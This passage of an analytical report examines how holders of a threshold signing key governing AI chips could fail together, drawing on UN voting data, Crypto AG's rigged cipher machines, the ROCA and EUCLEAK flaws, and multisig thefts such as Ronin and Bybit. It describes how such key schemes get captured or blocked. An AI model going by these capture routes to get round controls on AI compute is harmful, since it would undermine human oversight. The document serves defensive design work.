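The scale can also be misleading near its lower end. Iran scored −0.48 in 2021, which makes it look closer to the United States than Brazil, which scored −0.74. This is probably because the score compares a country's distance from the United States with its distance from China, so a country that votes even further from the United States than China does will score closer to zero. The problem is unlikely to affect the Five Eyes countries, but it would matter when choosing key holders from among America's opponents.

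A fourth measure comes from treaties. Two widely used datasets, Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions and the Correlates of War project's list of formal alliances, record which states have promised to defend, consult or refrain from attacking one another. Signorino and Ritter designed S partly to compare states' sets of alliance commitments. A treaty is a stronger signal than a vote, but treaties change slowly and record promises rather than behaviour. ANZUS stayed in force after the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand, and under NATO the United States makes the same formal promise to Hungary as to the UK. The datasets also leave out UKUSA, the agreement that most directly connects the five agencies, because it contains no promise of military help.

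### What public votes leave out

General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, as Brangwin notes, so a government can vote for one to please voters or a neighbour without having to act on it. Signing a chip update, by contrast, would have immediate effects, so a government that often votes with the United States at the UN might still refuse to shut down a data centre on its own territory.

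Recorded votes are also an unusual sample of what states decide. About 73% of General Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, according to the State Department's report for 2023, in a copy at Jewish Virtual Library. About 15% of the resolutions that reach a vote are about Israel, so a country's position on one conflict has a large effect on its score. States can also stay away to avoid taking a public position, and IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes a dataset intended to explain such absences.

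How a country votes on a single subject can depend on the exact text of the resolution. *2025 UNGA Resolutions on Israel vs. Rest of the World*, by the advocacy group UN Watch, lists Canada and the UK voting yes and the United States voting no on a resolution in September 2025. In December, Canada and the United States both voted against a resolution on a UN committee that investigates Israeli practices.

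In 2021, the UK scored 0.53 on all votes and 0.85 on economic votes alone, while New Zealand scored −0.36 and −0.47, so the gap between the two allies was about half again as wide on economic votes. In a longer study, *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation*, Airaudo and colleagues found that results varied substantially with the period and the category of votes, especially after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) examined whether a single dimension is enough to describe states' positions.

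A falling agreement rate doesn't show which country moved. Good Authority (2026) raised this objection to a newspaper analysis that concluded the world was moving closer to China, and argued that the United States had moved instead. Older figures support the general point. New Zealand's agreement with the United States rose from 39% in 2008 to 80% in 2010, and the average for the Western group of states rose from 46% to 76%. Two dozen governments are unlikely to have all changed their foreign policies within two years, so the main causes were probably a new American president and a different set of votes.

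Motives are even harder to infer from votes. Support for pro-Ukrainian resolutions fell from 141 states just after the invasion to 79 in December 2025, according to Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026). Fatigue, American pressure and changes in the texts could each cause such a fall, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which did. Ideal points have the same limitation. The 2017 method gives each country its own random error on each vote and has no term for one government influencing another. If the United States persuades New Zealand to change its vote, the method moves New Zealand closer to the United States, just as it would if New Zealand had changed its mind unprompted.

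The difference is crucial for a key because a government that obeys another will sign even an update it considers unwise, so the other government controls its share. Two governments that think alike each keep control of their own share and will sign the same update when both consider it wise, which may be exactly what the designers want. Both cases can produce identical voting records.

Secrecy makes the public record even less useful. An ordinary threshold signature does not reveal which holders took part, so a government could help an ally without its parliament or its neighbours finding out. It would then avoid the political backlash that kept Canada out of Iraq. A government could also quietly refuse an ally without embarrassing it. Historians cannot count the requests that governments granted or refused in secret, so the known cases do not give a reliable rate of help or refusal.

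### Who asks, and for what

Whether the five act as one depends on the request. They have exchanged intercepts almost automatically for decades. They agreed slowly on Huawei, after the United States had made it harder to disagree. The UK reportedly withheld information that could help to kill people in boats, but otherwise kept working with American intelligence. The UK, Canada and Australia acted together on Palestine without prompting from Washington, so removing the United States from a group of key holders would not make the other four independent of one another.

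Who makes a request matters as well as its subject. New Zealand might accept a security warning from Australia but be suspicious of the same warning from the United States, and the United States might give much less weight to a warning from New Zealand. A correlation between two holders is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show who influences whom.

Anyone assessing a group of states as key holders therefore needs, for each pair, at least separate estimates for requests to restrict a common rival, requests to restrict a friendly country and requests that would harm the signer's own industry. Each estimate should also specify which government is asking. The evidence for each will be thin, and converting it into a probability will take further assumptions, but a single figure would leave out differences that matter. If a designer read the UK's 2023 score of 0.73 as its correlation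 with the United States, the figure would probably be too low for an order to disable chips that smugglers had taken to China, and too high for an order to disable chips in London.

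## Shared equipment suppliers: Crypto AG and Infineon

Holders with opposed loyalties can still fail together if they buy from the same supplier. Iran and Iraq fought a war from 1980 to 1988, and both bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. Neither knew that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, owned it. Comparing the two countries' UN votes and treaties would not have revealed that they shared a supplier.

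The fullest account is *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation that drew on a classified CIA history and a parallel German one. Both histories present the operation from the point of view of the people who ran it, and the newspaper could publish only excerpts. *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), the report of a later Swiss parliamentary inquiry, accepts the CIA history as genuine but says some of its details about Switzerland are wrong.

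### One owner behind many customers

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, made a handshake deal with American intelligence in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic model whose inner workings came entirely from the NSA. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, splitting the cost equally. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved. The BND sold its share in 1993 to the CIA, which continued the operation until 2018.

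A typical weakness was in the stream of characters that a machine used to scramble a message. The stream looked random but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. American analysts could read 80 to 90% of Iran's messages, according to the CIA history.

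More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The files list at least 62 customers, including India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey, and the United Nations. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) puts the company's share of the non-communist market at 70 to 80%.

In 1981 Crypto AG's seven biggest customers were Saudi Arabia, Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya and Jordan. If each had kept one share of a 5-of-7 key in a rigged device, the CIA and the BND could have captured the key without any holder's cooperation. Yet the seven would have looked like a good choice of holders, since Iran and Iraq were at war with each other and only Italy belonged to NATO. Libya is a doubtful case, because Dutch intelligence sources told Jacobs that they never saw Libyan messages encrypted on Crypto AG machines, but the other six countries would still have held more than the five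 shares needed.

The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties, so they never bought from it. If those two countries had replaced two of the seven, five customers would have remained, which is still enough for capture. Preventing capture would have required replacing a third customer with another sceptical country.

### Changing suppliers did not always help

A customer who distrusted Crypto AG had few alternatives. Jacobs writes that only a few companies sold encryption devices on the world market and that Western intelligence services controlled most of these companies. Former officials told Miller that after the BND left, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and financially supported a third. Customers of the three companies might have thought they were independent of one another.

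Turkey, a NATO member, is the clearest example. In the late 1970s the Dutch company Philips developed a secure encryption machine called Aroflex, which NATO approved and Turkey bought to communicate with its allies. When Turkey wanted new machines for its internal messages, it turned to Crypto AG. The company's American and German owners argued over whether to sell Turkey rigged machines, and the Germans objected. The Americans then went to Philips through a Dutch security authority, and Philips made a weakened Aroflex for Turkey. Turkey was therefore exposed even though it was an ally and the machine came from another supplier.

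Knowledge of a deliberate flaw can also spread beyond the people who created it. In 1976, Denmark, Sweden and West Germany began to form Maximator, a secret alliance for intercepting and decoding messages. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The BND gave its partners details of the weakened algorithms, and each partner worked out for itself how to exploit them. During the Falklands War of 1982, a Dutch specialist explained to Britain's GCHQ how Argentina's Crypto AG machines worked, according to a Dutch source whom Jacobs describes as directly involved. A flaw built for two governments thus became useful to at least six. If the devices of AI chip key holders had a similar flaw, it might be exploited by someone other than the party that put it there.

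Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that its machines were weak, and later used the flaws with American consent. It kept this from its ministers, and did not tell a defence minister until 2019. When the Swiss federal police were investigating the company, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence services were behind the firm. The case shows that the kind of agency a government would consult about storing its key share can know about a weakness, exploit it abroad and tell almost nobody at home.

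### Why customers kept buying

The CIA and BND wanted flaws that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that Crypto AG could pass off as mistakes. After the Falklands War, Argentina suspected its machines. Crypto AG sent its scientific adviser, who was working for the CIA and BND, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and said the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

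In 1992 Iran arrested one of Crypto AG's salesmen, who knew nothing of the operation, and held him for nine months. At least half a dozen countries then suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran began buying again almost at once. Suspicion alone was therefore a weak safeguard, because governments couldn't confirm it and still had communications to protect.

People who could study the designs did better. Two of the company's engineers concluded that they could break one machine by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it might be unable to break it. The factory put it in 50 machines before managers noticed. The managers sold those 50 to banks and restored the weak algorithm in the rest.

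Switzerland also had experts who could check the machines it bought. GPDel found that Crypto AG had never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities. But another Swiss manufacturer, which its report doesn't name, had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies. The inquiry concluded that a state needs its own expertise in cryptography. It also concluded that Switzerland could sufficiently influence the security of its equipment only if the supplier developed and built it in Switzerland, ideally under proven Swiss ownership. Few potential holders of an AI chip key have an industry that could meet those conditions. Those that do would bring their own supplier, making the group more diverse.

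### ROCA: an accident in one library

Crypto AG's machines encrypted messages, so its owners still had to intercept a message before they could read it. A flaw in a device that creates signing keys can be easier to exploit, because the attacker may need only the public key.

A software library from Infineon, a German maker of security chips, had a flaw in how it generated RSA keys. The security of an RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, whose product forms part of the public key. Infineon's library chose these primes from far too small a set. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys et al., 2017) showed that an attacker could compute the private key from the public one. The flaw became known as ROCA, from the initials of the paper's title. Nobody has produced evidence that Infineon introduced it deliberately.

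For a common key length of 2,048 bits, the attack takes a single processor core at most 100 years, and 50 on average. If all seven holders in a 5-of-7 multi-signature scheme created their keys with the flawed library, an attacker could recover the five private keys needed in an average of 250 core-years, or about nine days on 10,000 cores. Excellent guards and honest staff would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't require access to the holders' devices.

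A key with a single dealer would be even more exposed. If the dealer creates an RSA key on a flawed device and then splits it, the attacker has to break only one public key, even if the holders keep their shares in seven different makes of device.

Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. The affected chips dated back to 2012, according to *Public disclosure* by CRoCS, the research centre at Masaryk University that studied the flaw. Dark Reading's *Factorization bug exposes millions of crypto keys to ROCA exploit* lists products from Google, Microsoft, HPE, Lenovo and Fujitsu, along with other companies' authentication tokens and software-signing tools. A buyer who chose three of those brands for diversity could have ended up with the same code in all three.

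### How Estonia responded

Estonians use their national identity cards to sign contracts, deal with government offices and vote online. In late August 2017 the researchers warned the authorities that the flaw affected about 750,000 cards issued since October 2014, in a country of 1.3 million people. The government announced the problem on 5 September and closed the public directory of card keys, which made the keys harder for an attacker to collect. Online voting in the October local elections went ahead.

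The authorities then offered an update that replaced the cards' RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys. On the night of 3 November they suspended the certificates of affected cards that had not yet received the update. Slovakia and Spain had also issued cards that were vulnerable because of the same library.

Estonia had no confirmed case of theft through the flaw, but it had to disable hundreds of thousands of signing keys at once. In threshold-scheme terms, this was blocking. If holders of an AI chip key discovered a shared flaw, they would have to choose between signing with keys that an attacker might already have and letting licences expire. Estonia could put new keys on old cards and publish the matching certificates, but this would not work for chips with the public keys fixed in their circuits.

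Anybody could recognise a key vulnerable to ROCA from its public half within microseconds. This helped defenders find the cards they needed to update, but it also helped attackers pick out targets. Many other flaws can't be detected from the public key.

### EUCLEAK: fourteen years of evaluations

Estonia's update changed the algorithm but left the Infineon chips in place. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's library for elliptic-curve signatures. The duration of one step in the calculation depended on secret values, and an attacker could measure it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

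Roche demonstrated the attack on YubiKey 5 security tokens, made by Yubico. Yubico's small hardware security module, the YubiHSM 2, also used the library. By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. Yubico replaced the Infineon code with its own in new products, but customers couldn't update the firmware of tokens they already had.

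EUCLEAK is much harder than ROCA to use against a group, because the attacker needs a few minutes with each device, the means to open it and equipment costing around €10,000. Although all the holders share the flaw, capturing a 5-of-7 key would take five separate break-ins or five corrupt custodians, and each theft would require effort and risk discovery.

The exception is a holder who attacks its own device. A government that wanted to cheat would have unlimited time alone with the guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie proposed as a safeguard against secret extensions. If it extracted the key through a flaw like EUCLEAK, it could use the key to sign anything outside the device.

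| | Crypto AG | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Deliberate | Apparently accidental | Apparently accidental |
| Who was exposed | Customers the owners chose | Anyone whose key came from the library | Anyone whose device signed with the library |
| What an attacker needed | Intercepted messages and knowledge of the flaw | A public key and computing time | A few minutes with the device |
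| Effort to attack another holder | Little, once messages were available | More computing time | Another theft |
| Time until publication | Decades | At least 5 years | 14 years |

The main practical difference between the deliberate flaw and the accidental ones is who knew first. Accidental flaws can go unused for years, and the researchers who found these two warned the manufacturers before publishing. Infineon had known about ROCA since February 2017, eight months before the public did. With Crypto AG, the attackers knew about the flaws from the start and the defenders learned last. An accidental flaw can give attackers the same advantage if an intelligence service finds it before an honest researcher does.

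### The market for hardware security modules

Holders of a key that governs AI chips would probably use full-sized hardware security modules (HSMs) rather than tokens. A handful of companies make most of the HSMs that Western governments and businesses buy. The table lists the main product lines and their owners as of 2025.

| Product line | Owner | Earlier owners |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | Thales (France) | SafeNet, Gemalto |
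| nShield | Entrust (US) | nCipher, Thales |
| CryptoServer | Utimaco (Germany) | |
| LiquidSecurity | Marvell (US) | Cavium |
| Crypto Express | IBM (US) | |

Smaller suppliers include Securosys in Switzerland and Futurex in the United States. China has its own manufacturers and certification rules, so a Chinese holder would almost certainly use a domestic module.

Thales appears twice in the table because it owned nShield when it agreed in 2017 to buy Gemalto, the owner of Luna. The deal would have put two leading rival product lines under one owner, so the European Commission approved it in 2018 on condition that Thales sell nShield. Entrust bought the business the following year. The Commission was protecting competition, and it might have no reason to intervene if a future merger left just a few key holders with one supplier where they had deliberately chosen two.

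Cloud services can hide the supplier. Amazon's CloudHSM, Google's Cloud HSM and Microsoft's Managed HSM have all run on Marvell's LiquidSecurity modules. If three key holders each chose a different one of these services, they would have separate contracts and administrators but rely on the same manufacturer's hardware and firmware. However, Amazon designed its own modules for its main key management service, and Microsoft has begun to install its own security chip in its servers.

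Two competing HSMs can also contain the same open-source code or processors from the same factory. Administrators often unlock an HSM with a set of smart cards, and only a few companies, including Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Samsung, make most of the secure chips for such cards. Two governments could buy different HSMs and still depend on the same card chip to control access to them.

### What certificates reveal about shared parts

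Buyers usually rely on two certification systems. The United States and Canada run the programme for FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules, and the Canadian partner is part of that country's signals intelligence agency. Common Criteria is an international system in which laboratories evaluate a product against a stated set of security claims. Both systems test one product at a time and don't test whether two products would fail together.

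The devices with the ROCA flaw had certificates under both systems, according to SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017). Routine tests check that a device calculates correctly, so they can miss a key made from badly chosen primes, which still produces valid signatures. Nemec and colleagues detected the problem by studying the structure of the keys.

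The EUCLEAK record suggests that evaluations, like key holders, can be less independent than they appear. If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much smaller than 5% or the evaluations shared a blind spot. A shared blind spot is quite likely, because laboratories work from similar lists of known attacks, and evaluations of new products often reuse results for already certified components.

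That reuse makes shared parts easier to trace. When a smart card contains a certified chip, its Common Criteria documents normally identify the chip and often the version of its cryptographic library. In *Chain of Trust* (2024), Adam Janovsky and colleagues followed these references between products across more than 5,000 certificates. They identified about a dozen components on which at least a tenth of all the certified products relied. A group of key holders could search the same records before buying and rule out some combinations of products that share a component.

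However, a search that finds nothing in common is weak evidence of independence. The FIPS programme lets a second company sell an unchanged module under its own name with a separate certificate, so two entries with different vendors can describe identical hardware. Certificates also don't list everyone who wrote the firmware or supplied the tools that built it, and they don't establish who ultimately owns the manufacturer, which mattered most in the case of Crypto AG.

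Holders would therefore need information that public certificates don't contain. They could require each vendor to list all its hardware and software components, subcontractors and beneficial owners, and to report any change. A vendor might agree to show this list only to an inspector whom all the holders trusted. A front company would presumably lie about its owners, but a false declaration would at least give the customer grounds to end the contract if the truth came out.

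### One good product or several obscure ones

If seven holders insist on seven different products, some will end up with one that hardly anyone has tested. Cryptographers generally trust an algorithm more after many people have tried and failed to break it, and the same reasoning applies to devices. A popular HSM has more customers reporting faults, more researchers examining it and a larger team to correct mistakes.

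To see how much worse the obscure products can be before diversity stops helping, suppose that a 5-of-7 group can either share one well-examined product with a 2% chance of a serious flaw or give each holder a different product with a higher, independent chance of one. If an attacker learns of the flaws first, five flawed products allow capture. If the holders learn first and stop using the affected devices, three flawed products are enough to block signatures.

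| Arrangement | Chance that flaws allow capture | Chance that flaws cause blocking |
|---|---|---|
| One shared product, 2% chance of a flaw | 2% | 2% |
| Seven products, 5% each | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| Seven products, 10% each | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| Seven products, 20% each | 0.47% | 14.8% |
| Seven products, 30% each | 2.9% | 35.3% |

The seven obscure products protect better against capture than the shared one until each is about 14 times as likely to have a flaw. They protect better against blocking only until each is about four and a half times as likely. The blocking figures are somewhat pessimistic, because researchers would rarely expose three unrelated flaws in the same week and a holder could often replace one device before the next problem appeared. The capture figures are optimistic to the extent that the obscure products contain the same parts.

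The case for a single product is therefore strongest when an interruption would do more harm than a forged signature, as in a licensing scheme where chips lock if nobody signs. Small suppliers can also go out of business or drop a product, as happened with the HSMs that long protected the internet's root key. A compromise is to use several well-examined products and limit how many holders may depend on each.

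A product's popularity is useful only if it leads people to examine the product closely. Both Infineon flaws became public because outside researchers were interested in widely used products and were free to publish what they found. They might never have looked for an equally serious flaw in an obscure chip. Even in these popular products, the flaws went undiscovered for at least 5 years in one case and 14 in the other, while the chips were in use.

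Crypto AG was the leading supplier for decades, but its machines received little open scrutiny. Customers couldn't compare their secret algorithms, least of all with their enemies. The company also made both secure and rigged versions, so one customer's careful inspection proved nothing about another's machine. For example, the Swiss government could truthfully have told Iran that its own Crypto AG machines were secure, even though Iran's were rigged.

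Holders who share a product can guard against that kind of selective rigging. They could order a single batch of devices, divide them by lot, and each take some apart before using the rest. The supplier then could not target a particular government with a weak device. It could still weaken every device in the batch, but all seven holders, including those with the best laboratories, would have a chance to find the weakness.

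## Shared control behind nominally separate signers: Ronin, Multichain and Bybit

Holders can buy different devices from honest suppliers and still leave one person in control of them. The best-documented examples come from cryptocurrency companies, many of which protect their customers' money with a k-of-n rule. Thefts show up on a blockchain, a public record of transactions, and a company that loses hundreds of millions of dollars usually has to explain how it happened.

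### Ronin: one company and a forgotten permission

Ronin is a blockchain that the game company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their deposits on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Nine validators, the computers that confirmed transactions, each had their own signing key, and the bridge released money when five of them signed. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, one short of the threshold.

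In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could easily serve, so it asked for help from the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator. The Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the arrangement ended in December but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022 attackers inside Sky Mavis's systems used its four keys and the old permission to sign two withdrawals, taking 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar. Fortune (2022) put the total at about $622 million.

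Ronin nominally required five signatures, but the attackers needed to compromise only one company, Sky Mavis. They got in through one employee, according to *Back to Building*, Ronin's later account of the breach. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, so it noticed the theft only six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

The four validators under one owner probably weakened the scheme more than the forgotten permission did. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each separate holder, the chance of capturing a 5-of-9 key with nine independent holders is about 33 in a million. If one company runs four of the nine, an attacker who takes over the company needs only one of the other five holders, and the chance rises to 1.1%, about 340 times as high. The permission then raises it to 5%, another four- to fivefold increase. Even if the permission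 had been withdrawn on time, the scheme would still have been far weaker than its 5-of-9 rule suggested.

Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five of nine because some validators had fallen behind the network or stopped updating, and with a higher threshold they could have blocked withdrawals. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, so any two validators could block a withdrawal, and a company that ran four could do so alone. It also moved its validators to new infrastructure and planned to require human involvement in very large withdrawals. The number of validators soon rose to 11, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run.

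Extra validators help only if other people run them, so it is hard to accept the claim in Ronin's alert that the small number of validators was the root cause. If Sky Mavis had run nine of 21 validators and had an old permission to sign for three others, the same attack would have captured a 12-of-21 bridge. Sky Mavis may well have meant to recruit outsiders, but setting a target number of validators doesn't ensure that outsiders will run them.

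### Multichain: one man's cloud account

Multichain was a service for moving assets between blockchains. It split its keys among servers using multi-party computation (MPC), a form of threshold signing. Separate operators looked after the servers.

On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. His colleagues learned that the operators had lost access to the servers. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to, according to the company statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023).

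Multichain's scheme blocked legitimate transfers before it allowed unauthorised ones. On 24 May, users found their money stuck, according to a timeline published by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Block reported that the team couldn't repair the service because the usual signers were locked out. Unauthorised withdrawals followed on 7 July. Blockworks' *Multichain* puts them at over $130 million, and other figures run as high as $220 million.

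News reports of Multichain's collapse don't give the threshold k, but no value of k would have helped, because whoever controlled the one cloud account could reach every share and shut out every operator. The claims about who owned what come from Zhaojun's colleagues, who had an obvious interest in saying that control lay with a man who couldn't reply. But the operators all lost access around the time he disappeared, which fits their story well.

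Multichain's keys still had, in effect, a single owner, Zhaojun, and the police had detained him. They also took his computers, phones and hardware wallets, so the company could say only that access was "with Zhaojun and the police". The cloud provider was another possible point of control, since it could presumably have switched off all the servers at once, even if every operator had a separate account.

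MPC did not prevent this, because it governs how machines combine their shares, not who may instruct the machines. Seven servers that all sign whatever one administrator sends them still form a valid threshold scheme. The Block's *MPC Wallet*, a general guide, notes that whether the shares need separate human approval depends on how a wallet's designers set its policy.

Multichain closed in July 2023 without making any repair, saying it lacked information and money. Operators in a similar scheme would each need an account in their own name that no colleague could close.

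### Bybit: separate signers and one screen

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept a large store of ether in a cold wallet (one whose keys stay offline). Moving money out of it took at least three signers, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers used Safe, a popular multi-signature service whose web page displays each proposed transaction and collects the approvals.

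On 21 February 2025 the page showed the signers a legitimate-looking transaction, but they were approving a different one. The thieves took 401,347 ether and other assets. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* values the loss at $1.46 billion.

The attackers altered the page through the compromised laptop of one Safe developer, without controlling any of the signers, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports. Bybit (2025) said in a press release that its own infrastructure was sound. Bybit had every reason to say so, but the company that ran the page agreed. In a statement from Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), Safe's developers also traced the attack to one of their own machines. The security firm Sygnia found the altered code on every computer used for signing, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer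 machine*.

The nominal k was therefore at least three, but the attackers needed to compromise only one supplier of information. The threshold rule itself worked, since the required number of authorised people had signed and outside reviewers found no flaw in the contracts that count the signatures. Requiring 30 signatures would not have removed the weakness, because all 30 signers would have relied on the same page.

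It would also have given Bybit 30 chances for somebody to check the transaction elsewhere. The signers' devices had small screens that could have served as a second source. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, asked publicly whether the signers had signed blind or had failed to verify properly. According to Communications of the ACM, they approved the transaction without checking the full details on their devices. People may skip such a check because they are busy. They may also skip it because the screen shows a long string of characters that means nothing to them, in which case the screen adds little independence as a second source.

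Safe's popularity didn't protect Bybit either, because the altered page changed only Bybit's transactions. As with Crypto AG's selective rigging, other customers had no reason to complain.

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials and brought the service back in phases, but signers still shared the same page. Safe also promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. That effort would do more for signers' independence if it let them check transactions with software that Safe doesn't supply.

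### Drift: two signers and the same outsiders

On 1 April 2026 Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million (Garcia, 2026). Any two members of its five-member Security Council could change the platform's rules. According to an early analysis by BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the attackers persuaded two members to sign administrative changes in advance, then later used the signatures to take control.

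The attackers did have to reach k signers here, but k was only two. Drift's account, as index.vn relays it, describes a group that posed as a trading firm, first approached people working on Drift at a conference in autumn 2025, and then met them in person at events in several countries over six months. The two council members may have used different computers and software, but that would have made little difference if both had come to trust the same visitors.

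Holders of an important key are likely to attend the same conferences, consult the same experts and know one another's friends. These links are hard to remove because holders who never meet anyone in their field would be poor judges of what to sign. But Drift's attackers also benefited from being able to store signatures. If each signature had expired within an hour, they would have had to deceive two people on the same day. A holder's approval of a flexHEG update could likewise expire much sooner than the update itself.

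Drift froze its remaining functions and removed the compromised wallets from the group of signers. This removal was necessary, but it didn't address how outsiders had gained the trust of the people who held the wallets.

### Binance: many keys and one signing service

In the largest theft of 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion on 29 October from Binance's hot wallets, which stay online to pay withdrawals. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that the attackers by then controlled three employees' computers and had reached the company's internal signing service. No k-of-n rule is known to have failed. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it.

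The Binance wallets were on about ten blockchains, and at least some of them had separate keys. But one signing system checked each withdrawal against the company's rules and then signed it. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* reports that the analytics firm TRM Labs concluded this system had signed for the attackers. The attackers did not need to steal any keys. The article also reports that the main phase took about 20 minutes. Binance's findings are still preliminary.

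Automatic signing could bring the same weakness to a key with several holders. Officials could examine a quarterly firmware update by hand, but they could hardly read thousands of chip licences a day, so each government would probably install a program to approve routine requests. If all seven governments used the same program, or one contractor ran it for them, whoever controlled it could issue licences in the name of all seven.

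The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) lists Binance's repairs, including closing the entry points, rebuilding the affected systems and expanding the detection of unusual behaviour. These should make the signing service harder to reach, but they don't by themselves require a second, independent system to agree before money leaves.

### Ownership, administration and information

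Common ownership gives one party the right to direct several key holders. Sky Mavis could direct its four validators because it owned them. Company registers and contracts often reveal such a link, although Crypto AG's owners hid theirs for decades. The remedy is to give some of the key shares to somebody else.

Common administration means that one party can operate several holders' machines, whether or not it has any right to decide for them. Zhaojun's cloud account is the clearest example, and Ronin's fifth signature is another. Sky Mavis didn't own the Axie DAO's validator and no longer had any reason to sign for it, but still had permission to. A list of owners would not have shown that permission, so an auditor also needs a list of everyone who can log in, install software, restore a backup or sign on another's behalf. The Multichain case suggests testing for common administration by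 suspending one administrator's access for a day and seeing which holders can still sign.

Common information means that one party decides what several holders see when they are asked to sign. Bybit's signers had this link even though they owned their keys and operated their own devices. To find it, an auditor has to trace each signer's information to its source. For a chip update, governments would need to know what the firmware does as well as whether they had received the right file. If they all relied on one laboratory's report, a false report could lead them all to sign.

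Asking the holders whether they were independent would not reliably uncover these links. Bybit's signers could truthfully have said that nobody else controlled their keys. The Axie DAO might have forgotten the permission and said the same in good faith.

The links also differ in how much a stricter rule would help. The table compares the number of signatures required with what the attackers needed, and includes the case where every holder must sign.

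| Case | Signatures required | What the attackers needed | Would requiring every signature have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | 5 of 9 | One company's systems | Yes, because four validators were outside the company's control |
| Multichain | Not reported | One cloud account | No |
| Bybit | At least 3 | One supplier's web page | Only if another signer had checked elsewhere |
| Drift | 2 of 5 | Two signers, deceived by one group | Probably, because the group would have had to deceive three more people |

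Adding holders has similar limits. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, needed 100 of its 150 validators to sign and changed its key every three days. White reported in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the service still lost about $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. Chainflip said it had identified how the key was exposed, but had not published its findings at the time. A hundred separate break-ins are very unlikely. Even if each validator had an independent 50% chance of being compromised in the same three days, the chance of at least 100 being compromised would be less than 3 in 100,000. A flaw in software that all the validators ran seems a more plausible explanation, though that is a guess.

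### Why the cases give no failure rate

The failure rate of these schemes is unknown, because nobody reports on groups whose signers remain independent and there is no complete list of groups to count. Four failures would be a rate of 10% among 40 similar groups and 0.1% among 4,000. Even a full list of thefts would overrepresent badly designed schemes, because thieves choose targets with a lot of money and weak protection.

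We also can't tell from the failures how common hidden links are. Suppose one in twenty 5-of-7 groups has a hidden controller who can sign for everyone, and that this controller has a 5% chance of being compromised. In the other groups the signers are independent, so each group has the 6-in-a-million chance of capture calculated earlier. About 99.8% of captures would then occur in groups with a hidden controller, even though only 5% of groups have one. We would therefore expect to find a shared link in nearly every case, whether such links are common or rare.

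The cases are also not independent of one another. American authorities attributed the Ronin, Bybit and Binance thefts to North Korean hackers, and Drift blamed North Korea as well. A persistent attacker that is good at deceiving employees will cause a series of failures that begin with deception. A different attacker, such as a government with power over a cloud provider, might cause very different failures.

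Records of failed attacks would help, but companies publish few of them. The Block reports that Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Comparing these with the one that succeeded would be misleading, because an attack that seemed to have been stopped in June became part of the theft that autumn. In June the company caught an intruder on an engineer's computer, replaced the machine and changed his credentials. By then the attackers had learned his role and his colleagues' names, and in October they gained control of his computer again.

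Cryptocurrency theft is visible on a public ledger, and customers complain when they can't withdraw their money. The capture of a chip-licensing key could be harder to notice, because the party that captured it could issue a few extra licences to its own data centres and leave everything else alone. Crypto AG's customers went decades without proof that anyone was reading their messages, so a lack of reported captures among government key holders would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

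## The internet's root key: many nationalities, one operator

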